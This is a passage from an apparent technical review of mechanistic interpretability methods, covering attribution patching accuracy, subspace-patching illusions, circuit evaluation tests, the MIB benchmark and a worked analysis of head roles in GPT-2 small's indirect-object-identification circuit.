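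Zhang and Wang tested the method on models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 124 million to nine billion parameters. The median error across all attention heads fell by 72% to 90% in the four models where they measured it. The results were more uneven for the five heads with the largest true effects, which matter most for finding a circuit. The table gives the average error for those heads as a percentage of the range of true effects:

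| Model and task | Attribution patching | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

In Pythia-410M, the patches were so large that a single step overshot and doubled the error. In the larger Gemma model, the estimates for factual recall hardly improved, and even with five steps they were too inaccurate to replace exact patches.

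The second-order term can also help identify unreliable estimates. Zhang and Wang divide its size by the size of the first-order estimate to get a reliability score, and suggest checking components that score above 0.3. The key in the attention example scores about 6, well above that threshold, even though one step of correction doesn't fix its estimate. In a real model, GPT-2 small, head L4H11 of the IOI circuit had the seventh-largest effect, at 0.765, but attribution patching estimated it at 0.174 and ranked it 27th. One step of correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The head's reliability score was 1.32.

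### Patching a single direction

A component's activation can carry several pieces of information at once, each along its own direction. To isolate one of them, researchers can patch a single direction and leave the rest of the activation alone. If **v** is a direction of length 1, and *p* and *p*′ are how far the target's and donor's activations extend along it, the patched activation is

*a* + (*p*′ − *p*)**v**.

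Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find the direction that, when patched, best produces a chosen change in the output. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that the patch can produce this change by activating a pathway that is inactive on ordinary prompts.

Their argument needs only two dimensions. Suppose a component outputs two numbers. The first is 1 or −1 depending on which name comes first in the sentence, but nothing later in the model reads it. Later layers do read the second number, but it is always 0. Makelov and colleagues call the first direction causally disconnected and the second dormant. Patching from a donor at (−1, 0) into a target at (1, 0) gives these results:

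| What the experimenter patches | Patched activation | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| First number | (−1, 0) | None |
| Second number | (1, 0) | None |
| Both numbers | (−1, 0) | None |
| The diagonal between them | (0, −1) | The output changes |

On the diagonal, *p* is 0.71 and *p*′ is −0.71, so the patch subtracts 1 from both numbers. The prompts differ only in the disconnected number, but the patch affects the output only through the dormant one.

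Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the S-inhibition heads, which send a position signal, and the name movers, which read it, but it contributes little to the IOI task. Its 3,072 neurons write to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space don't affect its output. The researchers ran DAS on this MLP and on the residual stream after it, then split each direction into a part that later computation can read and a part that it can't. The percentages are the share of the logit difference that each patch removed. Above 100%, the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

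| What the researchers patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Its readable part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Its unreadable part | 0% | 13.9% |

In the residual stream, patching the direction has about the same effect as patching the whole activation, and nearly all of that effect remains after the direction's unreadable part is removed. This split into readable and unreadable parts is approximate because it considers only what the name movers' queries read. In the MLP, patching a direction removes almost half of the logit difference, even though patching the whole activation slightly helps the model.

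In the conference version of the same paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) reported a stronger example from factual recall in GPT-2 XL. They used 40 pairs of facts with the same relation, such as the cities where two landmarks stand. Patching a direction in an MLP often made the model give the other fact's answer, while patching the MLP's whole activation or only the readable part of the direction had little effect. An edit to the MLP's weights can have the same effect as such a patch, which may explain why fact editing works in layers where tracing finds little.

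They expect dormant pathways to be common wherever an MLP lies between two components that communicate through the residual stream. The MLP's neurons vary with the signal, and some combination of them could write that signal back to the stream, even if the MLP has no part in the task.

### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues called these results an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label and regard the results as real facts about how networks represent information. Some of them developed DAS, and one, Atticus Geiger, also co-wrote the conference version of the paper they criticise.

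One of their objections is to the test that keeps only the readable part of a direction. They apply it to a toy network from the original paper, which turns an input *x* into three hidden numbers, (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs twice the second plus the third. The third number carries the signal. Patching it from a run with *x* = 5 into a run with *x* = 1 changes the output from 1 to 5, but patching only its readable part changes the output to 1.8, which is 20% of the full effect. The test therefore rejects the direction everyone agrees is correct.

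The 20% figure depends on leaving the readable part at its reduced length. If the readable part is rescaled to length 1, it keeps the full effect. But the readable part of the misleading diagonal between the first two numbers does too, because only one direction in this hidden layer reaches the output. The test therefore can't distinguish the two directions in the toy network, whichever calculation is used. It can be more informative in GPT-2 small, where the MLP has up to 768 readable dimensions.

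Wu and colleagues also point out that the MLP patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued in the original paper that this measure can mislead. A circuit often spreads a signal over several components, so a patch to one of them that removes almost half of the logit difference is significant even if it rarely changes the answer by itself.

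The strongest evidence that the MLP direction is misleading comes from a further experiment in the conference version. When the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices, they could still find a direction, and its effect was even larger. Random weights contain no learned information about the order of names, so finding a direction can't show that the trained MLP represents that order. Researchers can use the direction to control the model, but it is poor evidence of the MLP's causal role.

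### Activations outside the natural range

The diagonal patch works by creating an activation that no prompt produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that many common interventions do this. Some of these activations are harmless for the claim under test, while others trigger hidden pathways or dormant behaviour. The paper proposes training interventions with a penalty for moving activations away from their natural values along the directions that affect the output. The penalty reduces both harmful and harmless departures, but the researchers tested it only in simple settings and have no general way to tell which departures are harmful.

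In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu (2026) made the harmful cases measurable by planting hidden pathways in pretrained language models. The pathways are inactive on every benchmark prompt, so the models behave as before, but Liu can tell which interventions depend on them. On a task about gender, 81% to 100% of the successful DAS interventions worked mainly through planted pathways when the pathways were visible in the activity of single units. DAS often succeeded even when Liu prevented it from using the directions that carried the information.

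These figures show that optimisation readily exploits hidden pathways where they exist, but Liu put those pathways there, so we can't infer from the figures how common they are in ordinary models.

### What to test again

After a search with attribution patching, Kramár and colleagues advise patching the components with the highest estimates exactly, in descending order. This removes components whose effects the method exaggerated, but not the ones it missed. It is therefore worth reserving some exact patches for components with low estimates:

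- Those with a reliability score above 0.3. In Pythia-410M, this threshold caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. It flagged 40% of components, and about a third of those were that far wrong.
- Queries and keys whose patches change the attention pattern a lot.
- Components with a large direct effect but a small estimated total, since cancellation could explain the difference. Direct effects are cheap to compute for every component.
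- Components just below the cut-off for the circuit, where a modest error decides whether they belong.
- Components that the method misjudged on earlier prompts for the same task.

The last suggestion follows from Zhang, Zheng and Wang's *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026). In their GPT-2 example, four components accounted for 80% of the error, and the same components tended to be wrong in the same direction from prompt to prompt. They also patched a representative sample of neurons in Gemma-2-9B and shifted all the untested estimates by the sample's median error. This lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to patch the neurons with the highest estimates. But the shift doesn't change the order of the untested estimates, so it is less useful for finding a particular missed component.

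Kramár and colleagues put a statistical upper bound on the largest effect a search could have missed. They patch random subsets of the remaining components and compare the results with and without each one. The bound assumes that the components' effects roughly add, which is not true of redundant components.

For a direction found by optimisation, the first check is to patch the whole component on the same prompts. If patching the direction has a large effect and patching the whole component has almost none, the direction probably acts through a dormant pathway, though two real effects could also cancel out. A second check is to remove the unreadable part of the direction.

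A more direct sign is a component that starts to output something it doesn't output on ordinary prompts. Before the MLP patch in GPT-2 small, the layer's output along the direction that steers the name movers' attention barely depended on the order of the names, but after the patch it depended on the order strongly and with the opposite sign. Liu's automated test is also based on unusual downstream activity. It separated planted pathways from genuine mechanisms with a score of 0.82 to 1.00, where 0.5 is chance, provided the pathway pushed individual units outside their normal range.

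Running the same search on a layer with random weights shows how easily the search succeeds when the layer has learned nothing. Makelov and colleagues also recommend searching in the residual stream, where the whole signal must pass through the patched activation, instead of inside an MLP that the signal can bypass.

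## Testing a whole set of located components

The checks so far apply to one component or direction at a time. A search usually ends with a set of them, the proposed circuit, and the set needs tests of its own because components can behave differently together than they do alone. Wang and colleagues proposed three standards for the IOI circuit, and most later evaluations use some version of them:

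- Faithfulness: the circuit performs the task as well as the whole model. Researchers ablate everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the behaviour remains.
- Completeness: the circuit contains every component the model uses for the task. Removing some of these components should then affect the isolated circuit and the full model in the same way.
- Minimality: the circuit contains no component that is irrelevant to the task.

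### A faithful circuit without its backups

Suppose component A normally produces an answer, and B and C are its backups. The output is 1 as long as at least one of the three is intact.

| Proposed circuit | Output with everything else ablated | Output with only the circuit ablated |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 |
| A, B and C | 1 | 0 |

All four circuits are perfectly faithful. No circuit can be smaller than A alone, so faithfulness and minimality together favour leaving out both backups. They favour B alone just as much, so they can't be used to identify the primary component either.

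Testing for completeness reveals the omission. If the proposed circuit is A, the circuit outputs 0 after A is ablated, while the full model still outputs 1. If the proposed circuit is A and B, the gap appears only after both are ablated. A thorough test would try every subset of the circuit, or about 67 million subsets for 26 heads. Chen and colleagues therefore follow other researchers in using a simpler test: they remove the whole circuit from the model and check whether the behaviour disappears. Only the last circuit in the table passes.

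Testing minimality by ablating one component at a time would reject all three members of the complete circuit as irrelevant, because ablating any one of them changes nothing. A fairer test is whether a component matters once some of the others have been ablated.

The removal test can also miss edges. Chen and colleagues prove that the smallest circuit that passes it includes every edge into an OR gate but only one edge into each AND gate, because cutting one input is enough to disable an AND gate. The smallest faithful circuit includes every edge into an AND gate but only one into each OR gate. A circuit must therefore pass both tests to rule out both kinds of omission.

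Even then, a circuit can pass the removal test without containing any backups. If A, B and C all read a signal from an earlier component D, removing D alone brings the output to 0. A circuit containing only A and D therefore passes both tests, even though it omits the backups B and C. Ablating A while leaving D intact would reveal the omission.

Wang and colleagues report that their circuit did much better than a simpler faithful one but failed their hardest tests. The heads found by conditional co-ablation later closed part of the gap on one of those tests. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that many other published circuits also fail strict tests of sufficiency and necessity.

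### Ablating the whole IOI circuit

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ran the removal test on the IOI circuit with 1,000 prompt pairs. They replaced each head's output with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names.

| Heads ablated | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The circuit's 26 heads | 4.75 |
| The other 118 heads | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

On 860 of the 1,000 pairs, removing every head did less damage than removing only the circuit, so the result isn't due to a few extreme prompts.

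If the two groups acted independently, ablating both would lower the logit difference by 4.75 + 1.44 = 6.19. The actual fall is 2.52 smaller, which is a cross-interaction of −2.52 between the groups. (The figures differ by 0.01 because of rounding.) With the circuit intact, ablating the other 118 heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44, so these heads help the model. Once the circuit is ablated, ablating them raises the difference by 1.08, so they now push the model towards the wrong name.

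If those 118 heads were mainly backups for the circuit, they would matter more once it was gone, and the cross-interaction would be positive. Some of them could still be backups even though the total is negative, because many harmful heads could outweigh a few that compensate.

The figures also show that a circuit can score differently on the two tests. Relative to the effect of ablating all the heads, the circuit on its own keeps (3.68 − 1.44)/3.68 = 61% of the behaviour, while removing it takes away 4.75/3.68 = 129%. The 61% is not a fair score for the circuit as Wang and colleagues defined it, because they specified the token positions at which each head matters and ablated with averages, whereas Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched every head at all positions.

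### Removing one task without damaging others

A large removal effect can also come from damaging something that every task needs. In GPT-2 small, patching the first MLP on its own is enough to destroy performance on IOI and on the other tasks tested with it. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, therefore propose two measures. "Kill" is the removal effect as a share of the effect of ablating all the candidates. "Net" subtracts the average damage that removing the same circuit does to other tasks:

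net = min(1, kill) − average over other tasks of max(0, kill on that task).

A circuit that removes 90% of one behaviour and an average of 20% of the others has a net score of 0.7, while one that removes every behaviour completely scores 0.

They also developed a search method, JuntaLearner, that scores sets of heads. It starts by patching large sets, learns which heads make a set's removal most damaging, and gradually shrinks the sets. It can also hold some later heads at their clean values so that they can't compensate. In the IOI circuit, holding heads this way raised the score of the name movers from 0.14 to 1.16 and lowered that of their backups from 0.74 to 0.60, so the name movers ranked above their backups, as expected.

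The researchers compared JuntaLearner with other methods on five tasks in each of three models. The scores below average over circuit sizes, giving small circuits more weight, and 1 is the best possible:

| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Exact noising of one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
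| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

Matryoshka Attribution learns which components to keep, so its training resembles the faithfulness test. JuntaLearner's training resembles the removal test. The last method averages gradients taken at several points between the two prompts.

JuntaLearner barely beats exact noising of single heads, which ignores interactions between heads. This supports searching over sets less than one might expect, given how inaccurate single-head scores are for the name movers. JuntaLearner's clearer advantage is its speed in large models. On Llama-3.1-8B, it took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, while exact noising took 97 minutes. Holding all later heads fixed lowered all three scores in GPT-2 small and Llama, perhaps because the tests let every remaining head respond. In the third model, Qwen3-1.7B, it improved only the net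 score.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

In the example with two backups, A, B and C are equally good circuits by the tests of faithfulness and minimality. Larger models could have many more such choices. Ten separate OR gates with two inputs each would give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally small faithful circuits.

Méloux and colleagues (2025) examined this problem in toy models small enough for them to list every candidate explanation. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, they found that several different circuits passed the field's usual tests, as did several interpretations of what the components computed.

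*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* looked for the same problem in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, such as predicting D after "A B C D … A B C". The researchers divided the vocabulary into four bands by token frequency in the training data and added a control set that mixed the bands. They ran a greedy edge search three times for each of the five sets in each model, producing 75 circuits.

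The circuits contained different edges, even within the same band. However, edges found in only one band also helped on the others, and swapping internal activations between bands did not break the computation. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers conclude that the search was sampling from a family of interchangeable circuits.

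To check whether these tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the same procedure detected the difference. On the copying task, the procedure could still have missed an advantage of one or two percentage points.

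The result depends on removing edges individually. Many studies instead keep every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected outgoing edge. Doing so here raised the measured accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points, so this kind of test can make a poor circuit look faithful.

The researchers suggest repeating a search and keeping only the edges that most runs select. This is a sensible way to find stable structure, but it could discard backups. If a search keeps one of three interchangeable edges at random, each appears in about a third of the runs, and a majority rule drops all three. The shared core's high performance suggests that this wasn't a serious problem for sufficiency here. But to look for backups, it makes more sense to start with the edges that appear in only some runs and ablate them together.

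### Variation between prompts

A circuit can also change when the search uses a different sample of prompts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites a second 2025 paper by Méloux and colleagues, in which they found that gradient-based scores vary widely between inputs. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a team that recomputed edge scores on resampled data and found that some edges changed sign, so an edge could appear to help the task in one sample and hurt it in another.

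Exact patching has the same difficulty. For 22 of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the standard deviation of the denoising effect across prompts was larger than the average effect. Backup head L10H2, for example, has an average effect of 0.126 and a standard deviation of about 0.50. With 1,000 prompt pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.095 to 0.157. With 50 pairs, it would extend about 0.14 on either side of the average, which is too wide to show whether the head helps or hurts.

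Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats such results as estimates of a population average, which requires stating the prompts and interventions that the claim covers. For scores between 0 and 1, a simple bound gives the number of tests needed to estimate the average to within *ε*, with a probability of error of at most *δ*:

*n* ≥ ln(2/*δ*)/(2*ε*²).

Estimating an effect to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes 738 tests. A researcher who examines 144 heads and wants 95% confidence that all the estimates are this accurate can divide *δ* by 144, which raises the number of tests to 1,732 per head.

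The bound assumes that the researcher fixes *n* in advance. Researchers often check results as they arrive and stop when they look convincing, which makes false conclusions more likely. Asiaee recommends confidence sequences, which stay valid however often someone checks. One version works like a series of bets against each possible value of the true average, and it rules out a value once the bets against it have multiplied the starting money by 20. If a value is correct, the chance of this ever happening is at most 5%.

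Asiaee applied this to the IOI task by restoring heads' clean outputs in corrupted runs. Restoring the three name movers recovered an estimated 96.4% of the behaviour. The betting method needed 110 tests to establish that the true average was at least 90%. A simpler confidence sequence, whose width depends on the number of tests but not on how much the scores vary, could not establish this within 2,000 tests.

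The guarantee covers only the measured recovery. Denoising late heads also restores what earlier components contribute to their outputs, so a certified recovery of 90% from three heads doesn't mean that those heads perform 90% of the task. The certified recovery also provides no evidence about backup components. Asiaee's scores cap recovery at 100%, which hides overshooting.

The results also depend on the choice of interventions. In an image classifier, one simplified version of the network agreed with the original in 99.0% of tests when each internal unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, and in 68.9% when the chance was 50%. Asiaee recommends reporting results for several choices of intervention.

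### Models with known circuits

Researchers can check a search method directly on a model whose circuit they already know. Tracr is a compiler that turns a hand-written program into the weights of a transformer, so the program specifies which components should matter. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 Tracr programs from InterpBench, a collection of test models with known circuits. In 99 of them, the interaction term INT had an absolute value below 0.00001 for every component and pair of inputs they tested.

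Tracr produces this simplicity by storing each variable in its own part of the residual stream and having each operation read only the variables it needs. Patching one component can interact with the rest of the model only if a later operation, such as comparing two counts, combines that component's output with something else that changed. Even in the other 30 programs, the interaction was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching had an effect.

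An OR gate would produce a negative interaction, so the 99 programs show no sign of the kind of redundancy that hides a component from noising. A method that scores components separately can do well on these programs and still miss the backup components in a trained model. A better test would plant a backup and check whether the method finds it.

### What MIB scores

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to compare search methods on shared tasks. Its circuit track covers IOI, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question in four trained language models. Each method ranks the components or edges, and the benchmark keeps increasingly large fractions of them, from 0.1% to 100%. It replaces everything else with activations from another prompt and measures

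*f* = [*m*(circuit) − *m*(empty circuit)]/[*m*(full model) − *m*(empty circuit)],

where *m* is the logit difference. The benchmark summarises *f* across circuit sizes in two ways. CPR is the area under the curve, so higher is better. CMD is the area between the curve and 1, so lower is better. A circuit that exactly matched the model at every size would have a CPR of about 1 and a CMD of 0.

MIB also includes a model trained to implement a known IOI circuit. Integrated gradients scored up to 0.81 at identifying the circuit's edges, where chance is 0.5, but exact patching of single edges scored 0.28. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues suggest that exact patching may have scored lower because it used fewer prompts and tested each edge alone.

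Scores on the trained models have risen quickly, especially on CPR. Integrated gradients did best overall in the original tests. In the 2025 shared task, a combination of four methods reached a CPR of 2.43 for IOI in GPT-2 small, compared with 2.30 for exact patching of single edges and 1.85 for integrated gradients. CMD on that task was already as low as 0.02, which left little room to improve. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) then took first place on the leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the next entry.

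A CPR of 5.6 means that, on average, the circuits moved the logit difference over five times as far as the full model does. A circuit can do this by leaving out components that oppose the right answer, such as the negative name movers. CPR is useful for finding components that promote an answer, but a circuit that overshoots this much describes the model's behavior poorly. *Slaying the Hydra* subtracted CMD from 1 and added up the results for the benchmark's twelve combinations of model and task, so a perfect total is 12. Matryoshka Attribution's published circuits scored 1.0 and JuntaLearner's scored 9.1.

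Arora and colleagues themselves criticise CPR because, besides rewarding overshoot, it gives most of its weight to large circuits. Even a random ranking scores about 0.25, because *f* must rise to 1 once the circuit includes the whole model. Their proposed alternative measures how often the circuit favours the right answer and gives more weight to small circuits.

Neither CPR nor CMD directly rewards finding backups. Both keep the circuit and ablate the rest, which is the first test in the example with A, B and C. Once a ranking includes A, adding B and C leaves *f* at 1, and ranking them early takes places that other components could fill. A ranking that starts with B scores just as well as one that starts with A. Backups that add to the logit difference even when the primary component is intact can raise CPR, but so can any other component that adds to it. To reward finding backups, the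 benchmark would also have to ablate parts of the proposed circuit and compare the effects on the circuit and on the full model.

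## A worked case: assigning roles to heads in GPT-2 small

Testing a whole circuit doesn't establish what each head in it does. The IOI circuit is good practice for working this out, because Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured all 144 heads in GPT-2 small on the 1,000 prompt pairs described earlier, whose corrupted prompts use three unrelated names. They ranked the heads from most helpful to most harmful, and measured how much the effects of some heads changed when they ablated others.

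The table gives their results for ten heads, with ranks in brackets. For the backups, the fifth column is each head's noising score plus its cross-interaction with the three name movers.

| Head | Noising | Denoising | Interaction | Effect after group ablation | Role the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | +0.294 (12) | +2.575 (1) | −2.281 | In the ablated group | Name mover whose loss later heads largely offset |
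| L9H6 | −0.473 (142) | +1.085 (2) | −1.558 | In the ablated group | Name mover that noising makes look harmful |
| L10H7 | −1.249 (144) | −1.614 (144) | +0.365 | +0.27 | Opponent that depends on the name movers |
| L10H2 | +0.052 (29) | +0.126 (11) | −0.074 | +0.312 | Backup |
| L11H2 | −0.359 (141) | −0.361 (142) | +0.002 | +0.237 | Unsettled: backup or conditional opponent |
| L10H10 | +0.113 (20) | +0.481 (4) | −0.368 | +0.098 | Minor name mover |
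| L10H1 | +0.110 (21) | +0.257 (6) | −0.146 | +0.127 | Minor name mover |
| L9H0 | −0.024 (128) | +0.076 (12) | −0.100 | −0.015 | Weak name mover at most |
| L5H5 | +1.082 (2) | +0.020 (19) | +1.062 | +0.579 (only L8H6 ablated) | Provides the position of the repeated name |
| L8H6 | +1.214 (1) | −0.021 (133) | +1.236 | +0.711 (only L5H5 ablated) | Routes that position to the name movers |

### Name movers and their opponent

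As described earlier, denoising ranks L9H9 first, but noising makes it look like a minor contributor. Its large negative interaction doesn't show which other heads are responsible.

L9H6 is a worse case. It attends to "Mary", its weights copy names, and denoising ranks it second. But corrupting it raises the logit difference by 0.473, so anyone going by the sign would conclude that it works against the right answer.

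Overcompensation by L10H7 could explain this. That head suppresses names that earlier heads promote, so it suppresses "Mary" less when L9H6 stops promoting that name. If this reduction in suppression is larger than L9H6's own contribution, the model does better without L9H6. This could be tested by noising L9H6 while holding L10H7 at its clean output. If L9H6's effect then became positive, L10H7's response had been outweighing L9H6's contribution. If the effect stayed negative, some other component would have to be responsible.

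L10H7 ranks last under both noising and denoising, so a single score correctly identifies it as harmful. But that score doesn't show how much the harm depends on other heads. Ablating the S-inhibition head L8H6 halves L10H7's effect, from −1.25 to −0.62, and ablating the three name movers makes it positive, at +0.27.

That change of 1.52 also helps explain the name movers' low scores. Cross-interactions are symmetric, so ablating L10H7 first would raise the name movers' joint effect by the same 1.52. The corresponding changes for the eight backups, measured one at a time, total only 1.06. Noising therefore seems to underestimate the name movers more because L10H7's opposing effect weakens than because the backups take over, although the 1.06 total ignores interactions among the backups.

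As with the negative doses earlier, the positive score is ambiguous. L10H7 may have started copying "Mary", or it may be lowering "John" on prompts where "John" is now ahead. Recording the two names' logits separately, with and without L10H7, would show which it is doing. The head's weights make continued suppression much more likely.

### Which backups respond

L10H2 ranks 29th by noising score, so a circuit made of the 26 highest-scoring heads would leave it out. But its effect grows sixfold, from 0.052 to 0.312, when the name movers are removed. The final normalisation can't explain this growth, because it would scale the direct contributions of all heads by the same factor, and L10H10 in the same layer doesn't grow at all. L10H2 is therefore a backup in the sense used here. L10H6 (0.177 to 0.274) and L11H9 (0.045 to 0.111) grow by smaller amounts.

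L11H2's effect changes most, from −0.359 to +0.237. Wang and colleagues found that in the intact model it attends mainly to the first "John" and writes that name to the output, which explains why it does harm. It is unclear why it helps after the ablation, and the check on separate logits is needed here too. The choice of group also matters, because ablating only L9H9, the strongest name mover, changes L11H2's effect by just 0.008, so a search limited to that ablation would have missed L11H2.

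The labels are least convincing for L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0. Wang and colleagues call all three backups, but ablating the name movers changes their effects by −0.015, +0.017 and +0.009. The 95% confidence interval for L10H10 includes zero. In the intact model, these heads already have attention patterns like those of the name movers, and denoising ranks them 4th, 6th and 12th. The simplest interpretation is that they are minor name movers working alongside the main three.

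The architecture rules out recruitment for L9H0, because two of the name movers are in the same layer and the third is in the next one. Ablating them cannot change L9H0's output, only how later layers use it.

These heads may have received the label because of how Wang and colleagues chose the group. They took the eight heads that were in no other group and had a direct effect above 2% after the knockout, a choice they describe as arbitrary. Heads that were already active before the knockout could also pass this threshold. Alternatively, L10H10 and L10H1 may increase their direct contributions while later heads cancel the increase. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, which used zero ablation, L10H6's direct contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21, a larger proportional rise than in its total effect here. Measuring the direct contribution and total effect of all eight heads, with the same ablation and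 prompts, would show whether cancellation explains the difference.

The interaction scores don't predict which heads respond. L10H10 has the most negative score of the eight backups but doesn't respond, while L11H2 has a score near zero and responds most. The score compares the clean prompt with one in which every name has changed, which is a poor substitute for removing three particular heads.

### An important head that another corruption hides

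When the corrupted prompt contains three unrelated names, L5H5 ranks second in the whole model under noising. When the corruption swaps the two names instead, L5H5 and the other induction heads drop out of the top 26, because the corrupted prompt still repeats a name. If the swap covers every mention, the repetition also stays in the same place, so L5H5 passes on almost the same information in both runs.

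L5H5's denoising score of 0.020 also depends on the prompts, so it doesn't show that the head is nearly irrelevant. Its clean signal gives later heads the position where the repeated name first occurred. In the three-name prompt, that signal can direct the name movers only to a name that is neither "Mary" nor "John", so the difference between those two logits hardly changes. The same reasoning applies to L8H6, the head with the highest noising score. When the corrupted prompt still contains both names, restoring the S-inhibition heads can recover the full logit difference, as Zhang and Nanda found.

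The pairwise results connect L5H5 to the S-inhibition heads. Ablating L8H6 reduces L5H5's effect by 0.503, from 1.082 to 0.579. Ablating L7H9, L8H10 and L7H3 reduces it by 0.240, 0.203 and 0.067 respectively. If the four reductions added, ablating the whole S-inhibition group would leave L5H5 with an effect of about 0.07. This is only a prediction, because Vaidyanathan and colleagues don't report that joint ablation, but one would expect such a small remaining effect if L5H5 acts almost entirely through those heads.

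L5H5 also behaves as an induction head outside this task. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) lists it among GPT-2's five strongest induction heads on repeated blocks of random tokens.

### Routing and context tests for single heads

Wang and colleagues tested routing and context mostly on whole groups. They patched in S-inhibition outputs from prompts that changed the repeated name, its position, or both. The resulting logit difference was close to

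2.31*P* + 0.99*N*,

with an average error of 7% of the original value. *P* is 1 when the position signal is correct and −1 when it is reversed. *N* is 1 for the correct name, 0 for a random name and −1 for the other name in the sentence. The S-inhibition heads therefore carry both kinds of information, and position counts for more than twice as much. Lengthening the text before the names made no difference (3.57 against 3.56), so the signal seems to depend on relative position.

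Neither they nor Vaidyanathan and colleagues report the following tests for the individual heads.

**L9H9: pattern and values.** Take "John and Mary … John" as the target prompt and "Alice and Bob … Bob" as the donor. The right answer comes second in the target and first in the donor, so each patch should make L9H9 promote a different name:

| What comes from the donor | Name L9H9 should promote |
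|---|---|
| Nothing | Mary |
| Attention pattern | John |
| Values | Bob |
| Both | Alice |

If the pattern patch produces "John", L9H9 is routing, meaning that it selects a position and copies whatever name is there. If "Mary" stays ahead, the attention pattern doesn't determine the name. Given its weights, L9H9's own output will probably favor the predicted names, but the model's answer is less certain to follow because later heads offset so much of what L9H9 does. The experimenter should therefore also patch all three name movers, once with L10H7 free to respond and once with it held at its clean output.

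**L5H5: what it carries.** Here the target is again "John and Mary … John", and the patch replaces L5H5's output at the second "John". The table shows what should happen to the logit difference:

| Donor | If L5H5 carries position | If it carries the name | If it carries only the fact of repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice and Bob … Alice | No change | Falls | No change |
| Mary and John … John | Falls | No change | No change |
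| Alice and Bob … Charlie | Falls | Falls | Falls |

The last donor is the three-name corruption, so its fall of 1.082 is the scale for judging the other two. For the induction and duplicate-token heads together, changing the name had less than 8% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads, while changing the position had at least 88%. L5H5 probably behaves like its group, but a single head could carry something else without this showing in the group result.

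A further patch would show whether L5H5 produces the position signal or passes it on. This patch would keep the head's values from the target and take only its keys from "Mary and John … John", so that it attends to the word after the second name. If this is enough to redirect the name movers, the position information was already stored at that word and L5H5 passes it on. If the values from "Mary and John … John" are needed as well, the next step is to trace what they contain.

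To test how ablating the name movers recruits L10H2, one can ablate them, restore L10H2's attention pattern from the intact run, and let its values update normally. If its effect falls back towards 0.05, the ablation recruits the head by changing where it attends. If the effect stays near 0.31, the change must come from the head's values or from how later layers use its output. Holding the whole output at its intact value would distinguish these two explanations. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* gives some reason to expect a change in attention. In its analysis of only ten heads, later heads responded more strongly when their query weights were better aligned with the output of L9H6 and L9H9 (a rank correlation of 0.82), while key and value weights showed no such relationship.

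### How far the case generalises

The group ablation needed a list of name movers, and this case had the unusual advantage that Wang and colleagues had already compiled one by hand. The head groups also have fairly distinct functions. Vaidyanathan and colleagues warn that when a function is spread across many components, the components' interactions will be mixtures that are hard to interpret.

Researchers can sometimes choose the group without a knockout. *Conditional Co-Ablation* searched the intact model for heads that attend to the right name and have weights that copy it. The three with the largest direct contributions were the known name movers. Five weaker heads also qualified. Three were documented backups, and the other two, L11H1 and L11H6, also responded like backups. The published list may therefore omit some backups as well as include heads that are not backups. The selection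 still relied on knowing what a name mover does.

The method in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* does not require a list of backups. It ranks the heads that retrieve the name by direct contribution, leaving out copy-suppression heads, then ablates the top few and measures the response in the rest of the model. With a small set of components, one can test every pair. Vaidyanathan and colleagues did this for the first four MLPs in GPT-2 small on the task of naming a later year, a task in which no earlier study had looked for backups. Ablating MLP 1 lowered the score by 0.374, and ablating MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate effects, so each MLP partly compensates for the loss of the other.

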